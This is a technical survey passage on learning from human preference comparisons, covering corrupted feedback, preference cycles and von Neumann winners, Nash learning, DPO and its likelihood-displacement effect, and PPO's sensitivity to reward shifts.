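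The setting in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) is closer to that of Shi and colleagues. Episodes have many steps, and the learner compares each trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory τ₀. Ni and Lai subtract the features of τ₀ from those of every trajectory, so each reward becomes its difference from R(τ₀). Their objective is the average reward over the worst fraction *a* of trajectories, a common measure of risk. Adding a constant to all rewards changes this measure by the same amount for every policy, so the constant cancels in the regret.

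Wrong labels matter more with this objective, which counts only the worst fraction a of trajectories. The part of the regret bound that comes from flipped labels grows as 1/a, and the statistical part grows as 1/√a. When a is 10%, the first part is 10 times as large as for the ordinary average and the second about 3.2 times, because the errors can concentrate on the trajectories that count.

Both papers also tested their algorithms in experiments, whereas Shi and colleagues proved theorems only. Di and colleagues found that their method outperformed existing dueling-bandit algorithms under several kinds of false feedback. Ni and Lai simulated four attacks, and their weighted algorithm consistently had lower regret than a robust version without weights. These experiments support using weights, but the learners in them keep the reward.

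Working in comparison space has an advantage when the link hides more than a constant. The link in Shi and colleagues' counterexample maps a reward difference x to the probability ½ + x, clipped to between 0 and 1. Reward differences of 0.5 and 5 both give a preference probability of 1, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The reward-based methods of Di and colleagues and of Ni and Lai rule this out by assuming that the link has a positive slope at every possible difference. A learner whose regret is measured in win probability has the same regret in either case, so it doesn't need to distinguish them.

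## Comparison probabilities without any reward behind them

Shi and colleagues work with comparison probabilities but still assume that a reward generates them. Other theorists drop the reward altogether, mainly because people's choices may follow a pattern that no reward can produce, in which case there is no constant to recover.

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.7. If these probabilities came from a reward R, the differences R(A) − R(B), R(B) − R(C) and R(C) − R(A) would add up to zero, since each reward appears once with a plus and once with a minus. But under the logistic link each difference is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, so they add up to 2.54. The same contradiction arises under any increasing link with σ(0) = ½, because a probability above one half then implies a positive difference, and three positive numbers can't add up to zero.

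A Bradley–Terry fit still returns rewards for such data, but they depend on which pairs people compared. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the fit gives A, B and C the same reward. If they never compare C with A, it gives A a reward 1.69 higher than C's and predicts that A beats C with probability 0.845, although the true probability is 0.3. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) count this sensitivity to the data as a weakness of reward models. They add that developers have to relearn the reward when they collect new comparisons from an updated policy, whereas they could keep and extend a pairwise preference model.

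Choices can also rule out a reward without forming a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all with probability 0.7, perhaps because people notice which answer is better but not by how much. With a strictly increasing link, equal probabilities imply equal differences in reward, so all three differences must be the same. But the difference between A and C is the sum of the other two, so it should be twice as large as either.

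*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that cycles can appear when annotators with consistent rankings disagree with each other. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A. But disagreement alone can't produce the cycle in which each preference has probability 0.7. A person with a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so in a population of such people the three probabilities add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.1, so at least a tenth of the annotators must have cyclic preferences themselves.

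Link functions impose transitivity, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls their "decisive disadvantage". How much this matters in practice depends on how common and how strong preference cycles are.

### The policy that no other policy beats

A general preference function gives a probability P(a over b) for every pair, with only one constraint:

P(a over b) + P(b over a) = 1.

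P(a over b) and P(b over a) sum to 1, so an answer compared with itself has a probability of ½. Every comparison function derived from a reward through the logistic link satisfies this constraint, so these functions are a special case. For two policies π and π', P(π over π') is the average of P(a over b) when a is drawn from π and b from π'.

In the cycle every answer loses to another with probability 0.7, so there is no best answer. The usual substitute is the von Neumann winner, a policy, possibly random, that beats or ties with every other policy on average:

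P(π* over π') ≥ ½ for every π'.

To see why one exists, imagine a game in which two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability that their policy beats the other's. The payoffs add up to 1, and the players have the same options. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player can guarantee the value of the game, which is ½ by symmetry.

For the cycle, let the policy choose A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Its win probability against A is 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.7c. Since a + b + c = 1, this is at least ½ only if c ≥ b. The same calculation gives a ≥ c against B and b ≥ a against C. To meet all three conditions, the policy must choose A, B and C with probability one third each.

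The shares differ when some contests are more lopsided than others. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.7 and C beats A with probability 0.6. The von Neumann winner then assigns A, B and C probabilities of 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7. In a three-way cycle, each answer's share is proportional to how far the win probability between the other two is from 0.5, so C gets the largest share because A against B is the most lopsided contest.

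Reward fitting leads to a different choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* proves that an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit, with unlimited data, ranks answers by their average win probability against the answers in the comparison data. If all pairs are compared equally often, the average win probability against the other two answers is 0.65 for A, 0.45 for C and 0.40 for B. A policy that maximises the fitted reward therefore always picks A, though people prefer C to A.

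Kreweras proposed the von Neumann winner in 1965, long before RLHF, for use in voting, where it is called a maximal lottery. If one answer beats all the others, the von Neumann winner gives that answer probability 1.

Munos and colleagues argue that randomising also treats a divided population better. In their example, three types of people produce a preference cycle in which each answer beats the next with probability near two thirds. When one type is slightly rarer than the other two, the policy with the highest fitted reward always gives one answer, but it switches entirely to another when that type becomes slightly more common. The von Neumann winner gives each of the three answers about a third of the time and shifts these shares gradually. Part of this contrast comes from leaving out the divergence penalty. With the penalty, a policy trained on nearly equal rewards stays close to the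 reference policy and also changes gradually.

### Learning to compare whole trajectories

Chen and colleagues showed how to learn such a policy in tasks with many steps. They avoid estimating values partly because of the missing constant and partly because people compare whole trajectories, and their judgement need not be a sum over steps. Ordinary algorithms rely on such a sum, since they compute the value of a state by adding the next step's reward to the value of the state that follows. But a viewer may mind a robot's second detour only because it has already made one. The best action can then depend on the whole episode so far, while ordinary algorithms choose actions from the current state alone.

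Their algorithm, PbOP, runs two policies in each episode and asks which of the two trajectories is better. It has four steps.

1. It fits a preference function to all past labels by least squares and builds a confidence set around the fit.
2. For any pair of trajectories, it measures uncertainty by the largest disagreement between two candidates in the set. It does the same for its model of the environment.
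3. It keeps every policy whose estimated win probability plus uncertainty is at least ½ against every possible rival.
4. From the policies it has kept, it runs the two whose comparison is most uncertain.

Suppose the only policies are three single answers, A, B and C. The estimated probabilities are 0.55 for A over B, 0.8 for A over C and 0.7 for B over C, with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. C's probability of beating A is at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the algorithm drops C. B's could be as high as 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, so B stays. The algorithm therefore compares A with B, even though the estimate for B over C is more uncertain.

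Regret counts the shortfall of both policies in win probability:

Regret(K) = Σₖ [P(π* over πₖ,₁) − ½] + [P(π* over πₖ,₂) − ½].

Chen and colleagues assume that some policy π* beats or ties every other policy. Wang and colleagues point out that such a policy, the von Neumann winner, always exists because π* may be random.

The regret bound follows from the two selection steps. Let b(π, π') be the average uncertainty in comparing π with π'. A policy π that survives step 3 has an estimated win probability of at least ½ − b(π, π*) against π*. The estimate may be too high by as much again, so the true win probability is at least ½ − 2b(π, π*). With high probability π* also survives. Since the algorithm runs the most uncertain pair among the survivors, b(π, π*) is no larger than that pair's uncertainty. Each policy it runs therefore has a win probability against π* that falls below ½ by at most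 twice the pair's uncertainty. The next label helps to reduce this uncertainty, and the eluder dimension limits how fast the uncertainties add up over rounds.

With d_P features for the environment, d_T for the preferences and H steps per episode, the regret is at most of order

d_P√(HK) + d_T√K,

up to logarithms. Chen and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than order d_P√K + d_T√K, which leaves a gap of √H in the first term. They suspect that their upper bound is the loose one.

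The lower bound is proved on problems where each trajectory τ scores 1 with a hidden probability g(τ) and 0 otherwise. The higher score wins and a fair coin decides ties, so τ beats τ' with probability ½ + [g(τ) − g(τ')]/2. These preferences come from a reward g with a linear link, so they contain no cycles. For a given number of features, allowing cycles therefore doesn't change how regret grows with d_T or K.

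A flat link function is still a problem, as it is for other learners that work with comparison probabilities. For a logistic preference function, Chen and colleagues' bound on the eluder dimension includes the square of the ratio between the steepest and flattest slopes. This square is about 30 million for reward differences of up to 10.

Step 3 is the practical obstacle because it compares every policy with every rival, including policies that depend on the whole history. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is computationally inefficient, and Wang and colleagues say this is true in general even for small sets of states and actions.

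### Two copies of the environment

Wang and colleagues avoid the search over policies by using existing algorithms for games. Their Preference-to-Reward interface requires a hidden reward, so here they use a different construction. They create two copies of the environment, and each player acts in one copy and sees only that copy. At the end, an annotator compares the two trajectories, and the preferred player scores 1 and the other 0. If neither player can improve their score by changing only their own policy, each is playing a von Neumann winner.

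When people judge only the final states, each player can treat the score as an ordinary reward on the last step. The same final state can earn different scores as the opponent's play changes, so each player needs an algorithm that works even when an adversary changes the rewards between episodes. Such algorithms guarantee low average regret, meaning that no fixed policy would have done much better over the same episodes. If both players have low average regret, their play averaged over the episodes is close to an equilibrium.

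Wang and colleagues prove that if each algorithm's regret is at most B√K after K episodes, then (4B/ε)² episodes are enough to find an ε-approximate von Neumann winner, one that no policy beats with probability above ½ + ε/2. With B = 10 and ε = 0.1, 160,000 episodes are enough to find a winner that no policy beats with probability above 0.55. The method is computationally efficient for small sets of states and actions and for some linear models. If people judge the whole trajectory, Wang and colleagues instead adapt an optimistic likelihood method, which covers many more environments but is harder to compute.

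### Nash learning for language models

Munos and colleagues apply the game to language models and call the method Nash learning from human feedback. They train a preference model that takes a prompt and two answers and returns the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Developers can start by prompting a language model to pick the better answer, then train it further on human comparisons.

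The players choose policies π and π', and each pays for departing from the reference policy. The first player's payoff is

P(π over π') − β·KL(π) + β·KL(π'),

where KL is the divergence from the reference policy. This game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy π*. It satisfies

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y over π*)/β).

A policy that maximises reward under the divergence penalty has the same form, with the reward in place of P(y over π*). So the equilibrium again gives each answer its own score, but this score is the probability of winning against π*, and its level is known. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), which builds on Nash learning, identifies this solution as a quantal response equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced that concept in 1995 for players who favour better options without always choosing them.

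Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a reward because the best policy depends on the opponent, which changes during training. In the cycle with probabilities of 0.7, the best reply to A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A. A learner that always trains against its latest policy can repeat this cycle forever. Standard methods solve this by averaging all past policies, which would require storing many copies of a large model.

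Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, needs only the current policy and the reference. At each step it mixes the two into an opponent, computes each answer's win probability against this opponent, and raises the probability of the answers that win more often. Suppose the current policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the reference gives one third to each, β is 0.1 and the step size is 1. The opponent is then (0.573, 0.213, 0.213). A, B and C beat it with probabilities 0.500, 0.428 and 0.572, and the new policy is (0.573, 0.198, 0.229). The overused answer A becomes less likely, and C, which beats A, becomes more likely.

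After T steps, the divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). With β = 0.1, about 8,000 steps guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1. The proof assumes exact win probabilities and a separate probability for every answer, so it doesn't cover neural networks trained on samples.

Munos and colleagues tested neural versions on summarising text, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best Nash-MD model beat all 13 other models, including an ordinary RLHF model, which it beat in 59.8% of comparisons. A model trained only to beat the starting model did so in 94.3% of comparisons, but the RLHF model did so in 99.0%, which suggests that differences in how well training worked also affected the results. Munos and colleagues did not tune the methods closely, and they warn that the experiment does not prove Nash learning is superior, partly because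 the two approaches learned from different models of preference.

The win rates contain small cycles. The RLHF model beat a model trained against itself in 51.1% of comparisons, that model beat one built from averaged parameters in 51.2%, and the averaged model beat the RLHF model in 51.0%. Margins this small may be noise. One of the 14 models beat all the others, so choosing among them would not have required randomising.

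A theoretical argument also favours Nash learning when every annotator has a reward but these rewards differ. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* measures a method by the worst-case ratio of the highest average reward any policy could achieve to the average reward the method's policy achieves. Annotators follow Bradley–Terry models with rewards between 0 and 1, multiplied by a steepness s. For large s, no method that sees one comparison per annotator can guarantee a ratio below about s/2. Nash learning guarantees a ratio of about s/2, while the worst-case ratio for reward fitting without a penalty is at least about s. Modelling the pairs directly can therefore give a better guarantee on people's average reward than fitting a single reward to all of them.

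### Learning without deliberate exploration

The divergence penalty also changes how much a learner needs to explore. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* studies a learner that adds no bonus for uncertainty. In each round, the learner compares an answer from its current policy with one from the reference policy, fits a preference function by maximum likelihood, and adopts the equilibrium policy for that fit. In the Bradley–Terry version, it instead fits a reward and adopts the policy that is best for that reward. The uncertainty there is only about reward differences, so any constant added to the reward cancels.

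The paper proves a regret bound that grows as log T over T rounds for both general and Bradley–Terry preferences. Earlier work on general preferences implied a √T bound. Regret for general preferences is the policy's loss against its worst-case opponent, with the penalty included, while for Bradley–Terry preferences it is the loss in penalised reward.

Exploration comes from the reference policy. If win probabilities and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty gives each answer a probability between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its reference probability. It therefore never rules out an answer that the reference policy might give, and comparisons with reference answers keep providing information about all the answers that remain possible.

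Growth is slower because the penalised objective is smooth around its maximum, so a small estimation error e lowers the objective by only about e². If the error in round t is 1/√t, the errors over 10,000 rounds add up to about 199, but their squares add up to only 9.8.

The drawback is a factor of e^(1/β) in the bound, which is about 22,000 when β = 0.1. Ignoring all other factors, 22,000·log T falls below √T only after about 340 billion rounds. The result is much more informative when the penalty is strong.

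When learning from a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons sufficient to guarantee a loss of at most ε grows as 1/ε for both general preferences and the Bradley–Terry model, provided the data cover the answers the reference policy gives. With β = 1, however, the constant multiplying 1/ε is about 95,000 for general preferences and 120 for the Bradley–Terry model. With β = 0.1, the bound for general preferences contains e^80. These are upper bounds on the number of comparisons needed, and the true number may be far smaller.

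In simulations with six possible answers and β = 1, greedy learning had slightly higher regret than methods with a bonus, but its regret grew at a similar rate. The general preference model in these simulations had 125 features and the Bradley–Terry model had 25.

### What the reward was good for

That difference in size reflects a general problem, since a reward for 1,000 answers has 999 free differences, while a general preference function has 499,500 free probabilities, one for each pair. Shared features reduce both numbers, but there is still more to learn about a function of pairs. The Bradley–Terry model can predict how A fares against C from their comparisons with B, whereas a general preference function allows any probability from 0 to 1 for that pair. If a reward does lie behind people's choices, a learner that ignores the reward loses this link between comparisons.

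Without a reward, a single answer also has no score. Picking the best of 64 answers takes 64 evaluations with a reward model, but comparing every pair takes 2,016. The developer could instead score every answer by its win probability against one fixed answer, but in a cycle, which answer scores highest depends on the fixed answer chosen. In the uneven cycle above, C scores highest against A, A against B, and B against C.

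### Evidence of cycles

Wang and colleagues cite 1969 experiments by Tversky in which people made intransitive choices. Munos and colleagues are more cautious and say that researchers have long studied whether individuals have intransitive preferences. They base their case more on cycles that arise from averaging preferences over people.

Language models that act as judges do produce cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare answers from groups of three chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo's judgements were intransitive for 8.5% of instructions when all three chatbots were about equally good, and for 4.0% in the groups where this happened least. GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements were intransitive for between 21% and 23% of instructions in every group.

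A judge that flipped a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's results are close to guessing. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model could not tell the answers apart and mostly followed its biases, including position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. They had each pair judged in both orders to reduce this bias, but cycles remained. Both judges are old models, and the stronger one produced far fewer cycles, so the rates may be lower for current models.

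When Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 chatbots, although the sizes of the win rates did not fit a single scale exactly. To address this, they compared every pair of chatbots and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%. So a single score worked well for ranking whole systems even though the judge was not fully consistent. But cycles on individual instructions matter for a policy, because it has to choose an answer to each prompt.

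Whether developers should preserve those cycles depends on their cause. *ELSPR* (2025) treats them as errors and removes inconsistent judgements from the data used to train judge models. That makes sense when a judge can't distinguish the answers, but it would delete some people's preferences when the cycles come from disagreement between groups. The strength of a cycle matters too. If each answer beats the next with probability 0.52, a policy that always gives the same answer loses to its strongest rival only 52% of the time, so using a reward model, which ignores the cycle, does little harm. At 0.7, the policy loses 70% of the time, which is ten times as far above 50%. Xu and colleagues' percentages of intransitive instructions don't distinguish weak cycles from strong ones.

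## Writing the reward in terms of the policy

Developers can assume that a reward lies behind people's choices without training a reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) express the reward through the language model's own probabilities, so their method, DPO, never needs the missing constant. The reward still has an anchor, because the probabilities of all answers to a prompt must add up to 1.

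### From the penalised objective to a loss on the policy

DPO starts from the standard RLHF objective, average reward minus the divergence penalty. For a prompt x and a policy π, this is the average, over the policy's answers y, of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

To find the best policy, multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescale:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

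Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers, so the new probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β·KL(π, π_r), where KL is the divergence of π from π_r. The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π = π_r, so π_r is the unique best policy.

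Computing π_r this way is impractical, because Z(x) sums over every possible answer. But Z(x) is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when people compare two of them. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

P(y over y') = σ(β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − β log[π_r(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x)]).

This formula contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. DPO replaces π_r with the policy being trained and fits that policy by maximum likelihood. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability above, with the winner as y and the loser as y'.

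Each training step raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, just as reward fitting raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's. DPO needs no separate reward model, and developers don't have to generate answers during training.

### One reward from each class

We call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Such a difference does not affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Equivalent rewards also have the same best policy under the divergence penalty, because adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator of π_r and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β).

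Rafailov and colleagues prove that each class contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π/π_ref), provided that β is positive and the reference policy gives every answer some probability. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class produces a reward of this form. Suppose the class contained a second such reward, equal to the first plus f(x), with policy π' in place of π. Then π' would equal π · exp(f(x)/β) for every answer. Each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so exp(f(x)/β) = 1 and f(x) = 0.

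Suppose the answers A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β = 1. The best policy gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The implied rewards, log(π/π_ref), are 0.691, −0.309 and −1.309. Adding 100 to each original reward raises log Z from 1.309 to 101.309 but leaves the policy and the implied rewards unchanged.

DPO's form therefore anchors the reward by requiring the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy to be 1 for each prompt. An implied reward of zero means that the answer keeps its reference probability, not that it is mediocre. If a prompt has only two possible answers and they are of equal quality, both have an implied reward of zero, whether they are excellent or terrible.

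*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) anchors the reward differently, by setting its mean under the reference policy to zero for every prompt. In the example, this gives rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Both anchors give the same choice probabilities, penalised policy and top-ranked answer.

The choice of anchor does affect some calculations, however. The highest achievable value of the penalised objective is β log Z(x), and DPO's anchor makes this zero for every prompt. The optimism bonus of Mei and colleagues, which favours rewards with a high J*, would then be zero for every candidate reward and couldn't encourage exploration.

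With exact optimisation, DPO over the policies induced by a class of rewards is equivalent to fitting a reward from that class and then computing its best penalised policy. Kang uses this equivalence to transfer a guarantee between the two methods. If the best answer leads by at least a fixed margin under every candidate reward, the total expected loss from picking the top-ranked answer stays bounded however many rounds of comparisons an online learner runs. The guarantee does not cover the random answers the policy generates to collect feedback.

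### Both answers can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so many policies can fit the same comparisons. Suppose annotators compare only A with B, and A wins 73.1% of the time. If the starting policy gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, the policy (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) fits these data perfectly. So does (0.146, 0.054, 0.800), which lowers the probability of both compared answers and raises that of C, which nobody evaluated. The missing constant reappears here as an unknown probability, because C is a separate group in the comparison graph and its level relative to A and B is unknown.

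An explicit reward model leaves C's reward just as undetermined, and in both methods the outcome depends on the network. If the policy had a separate adjustable score for each answer, DPO would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. Training would end at (0.507, 0.186, 0.307), with A more likely than before.

Language models, however, compute the score of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) from a shared internal vector, so a change that widens the gap between two tokens' scores also changes other tokens' scores. In a simplified example, three tokens lie on one scale of agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. A token's score is its position multiplied by a number h that the model computes from the prompt. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" increases h, because a larger h widens the gap between their scores. If h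 rises by 1, the scores of "No" and "Never" fall by 1 and 1.5, but the score of "Yes" rises by 1.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in real models in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call a fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". They trained three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one prompt at a time, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement and had single-token answers. In every setting, the preferred token's probability fell during training, and the largest drop, averaged over ten prompts, was between 0.21 and 0.96. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose.

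Some of these shifts are harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as lower-case "yes" gained probability instead. The outcome was worse when Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on the SORRY-Bench test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The effect also extends to test data, where *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports a large drop in the likelihood of both chosen and rejected answers.

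A falling probability is not always a mistake, though. In the example with three rewards, people prefer B to C, but the best policy lowers B's probability from 0.333 to 0.245 because A is even better. To judge whether displacement is harmful, developers have to look at which answers gain probability.

One remedy, which DPO-Positive uses, is to add a loss term that favours a high probability for the preferred answer. The DPO loss alone does not constrain the level of that probability.

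Razin and colleagues instead remove training pairs whose two answers look too similar to the model. For each answer they add up the model's internal vectors, one per token, to get s⁺ for the preferred answer and s⁻ for the rejected one. Their similarity score is

s⁺·s⁻ − s⁺·s⁺,

and their theory links a high score to a fall in the preferred answer's probability. In the refusal experiment, removing high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of safety more effectively than adding the extra term. It also discards comparisons, and those between similar answers may contain information that developers want.

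### Which parts of PPO react to a shift

Developers who fit an explicit reward usually need reinforcement learning, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to train the policy. The constant doesn't affect which policy maximises the penalised reward, but it can affect PPO's updates during training. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves that PPO can update the policy differently for two equivalent rewards, whereas DPO makes the same update for both.

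PPO generates an answer, scores it and subtracts the score predicted by a second network, the critic. The result is the answer's advantage. A positive advantage raises the answer's probability and a negative one lowers it. If answers A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0 and the critic predicts 1, their advantages are 1, 0 and −1. If a developer adds 100 to every reward but starts with the same critic, the advantages become 101, 100 and 99. PPO then strongly raises the probability of whichever answer it generates, even C.

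Averaged over many answers, the extra 100 cancels, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and the policy can't raise all of them. But each batch contains only a sample, so the updates become much noisier. Two other parts of PPO also react to the shift:

- Clipping stops an update once an answer's probability has changed by more than a set factor. The sign of the advantage determines whether the upper or the lower limit applies. When a shift flips signs, clipping drops different samples from the update, and the shift may no longer cancel even on average.
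- PPO treats each token as a separate action and spreads the final score backwards over the answer. While the critic stays the same, a shift of c adds c·gᵏ to the advantage of the token k places before the end, where g is a discount factor. With g = 0.95, a shift of 100 adds 100 at the last token, 60 ten tokens earlier and 0.6 a hundred tokens earlier.

The critic gradually learns a constant shared by all prompts, so such a constant is mostly a problem early in training. If each prompt has its own constant, the critic has to learn an arbitrary function of the prompt that contains no information about people's preferences. Subtracting the dataset's average reward removes only a constant shared by all prompts. Rafailov and colleagues mention a better baseline from earlier work, the reward of a human-written answer to the same prompt.

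Another option is to generate K answers to the same prompt and subtract their mean reward from each. If c(x) is the shift for that prompt, then

[rᵢ + c(x)] − mean of [rⱼ + c(x)] = rᵢ − mean of rⱼ.

The right-hand side is the average of rᵢ − rⱼ over the K answers j, so this method uses only what within-prompt comparisons can identify. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1, 0 and −1, and so do rewards of 102, 101 and 100. The method has no critic that would need to adjust to the added 100.

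Wu and colleagues use the case K = 2 in their algorithm, P3O. In tests on a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons. P3O also beat a version of DPO that labels newly generated answers with the reward model. The two had nearly equal rewards, but P3O won because DPO had moved further from the reference policy. These results support P3O as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of the missing constant, because P3O also has no critic and treats each answer as a single action, and the experiments didn't include PPO runs on deliberately shifted rewards.

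### When a separate reward model helps

DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same best policy in theory, so differences between them must come from optimisation, limited models or limited data. In a film-review task, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO could use the true reward, so PPO's shortfall there came from optimisation. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of forum posts beat human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons, and PPO's did so in 57%. The models had at most 6 billion parameters.

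In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study the limits of the models by assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. (This is not the Shi group that studied labels from several sources.) They also assume Bradley–Terry preferences and comparisons of answers drawn from the reference policy. They judge a policy by its true reward minus the divergence penalty, so constants cancel when they compare methods. A model class is misspecified if it doesn't contain the function the method is meant to learn.

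| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both find the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the best policy; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No | Equal if the two classes match up to constants; otherwise either can win |

An example shows why a weak policy class hurts DPO. Suppose answers F, G and H have rewards 10, 0 and 1, with β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, but the policy must give F and G the same probability. RLHF uses the rewards directly. F and G average 5, which is 4 more than H, so RLHF gives H a probability of 0.009. DPO instead fits a single log-ratio to the comparisons of F with H and G with H. F almost always beats H and G beats H 27% of the time, an average of 63%, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.55.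 DPO therefore gives H a probability of 0.224. The DPO policy's penalised value is 4.08, compared with 4.60 for RLHF.

Suppose the policy can distinguish F from G but the reward model can't. The reward model places both 0.55 above H, so RLHF ends up with the policy that DPO had before, worth 4.08, while DPO finds the best policy, worth 8.90. If neither model can distinguish F from G, both methods end up at 4.08.

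Collecting new comparisons during training sometimes helps DPO. Shi, Zhou and colleagues construct a problem where the reward and policy classes match but are both misspecified. There, online DPO, which learns from answers generated by its current policy, beats both standard DPO and RLHF. In another problem, where only the policy class is misspecified, online DPO still does worse than RLHF.

An earlier theoretical comparison, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024), reached a compatible result for linear rewards. If the true reward isn't linear but the policy class contains the best penalised policy, RLHF has an additional error that more data cannot remove. Adjusting β can control the corresponding error in DPO.

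Shi, Zhou and colleagues think that a misspecified policy is more common in practice than a misspecified reward. A reward model scores a finished answer, while a policy must choose each token based on everything that could follow. They show how this affects learning from limited data, using an example in which answers have two tokens. The first token's contribution to the reward depends on only k of d features, but the best policy must also account for the second token when choosing the first, which can make all d features relevant.

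With n comparisons, a reward learner that searches for a solution with few features has an error of at most order √(k log d/n), while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. If d = 1,000 and k = 5, and we ignore constants, the bounds at 1,000 comparisons are 0.19 for reward learning and 1 for DPO. But d/n shrinks faster as n grows, so beyond about 29,000 comparisons these two bounds no longer show that reward learning has the smaller error. A reward learner that searches all small sets of features has a better bound, of order k log d/n, which preserves the advantage at any sample size but is much harder to compute. The theorem also assumes that both learners have the correct weights for the second token.

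The experiments used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. The researchers weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. When only one was weakened, the results matched the theory. When both were weakened, there was also a gap, which they attribute to a reward model that was too weak. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models outperformed the rewards implied by DPO as the amount of data fell.

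Shi, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small. They also replaced PPO with a method that fits differences between the rewards of two answers. Any constant added to the reward cancels in those differences, so the experiments compare RLHF and DPO without the sensitivity to such constants that PPO would add.

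## Whether reward and win probability rank policies alike

In their work on labels from several sources, Shi and colleagues measure regret by how often a policy beats a fixed reference policy. Most other work on learning from comparisons measures regret in reward. Adding a constant to every reward changes neither measure, so the missing constant is no reason to prefer either. But the best policy under one measure may not be the best under the other, and a learner that does well on one may then do badly on the other.

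### When the best policy is the same

Suppose a chatbot always gives the same answer to a prompt. If that answer has reward R and the reference answer has reward r, the chatbot wins with probability σ(R − r), which rises with R. If the reference policy's answer varies, the win probability is the average of σ(R − r) over its answers, which also rises with R. Single answers to one prompt therefore rank the same by win probability as by reward, whatever the reference policy.

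With many prompts, the same policy is still best by both measures. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves that under the Bradley–Terry model one policy has the highest win probability against every opponent. This policy gives the highest-reward answer to each prompt, so it also has the highest average reward. The result requires a policy that is free to choose the best answer every time. The policy isn't free to do this if there is a divergence penalty, if the network can't represent the best policy, or if chance in the environment helps decide the outcome.

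### A gamble and a sure thing

Suppose a robot can follow one of two policies. Policy 1 always earns a reward of 1. Policy 2 earns 4 or −1 with equal chance, an average of 1.5, so it is better by average reward. Under the logistic link, which policy has the higher win probability depends on the reference:

| Reward of the reference | Policy 1 wins | Policy 2 wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.625 |
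| 1 | 0.500 | 0.536 |
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.253 |

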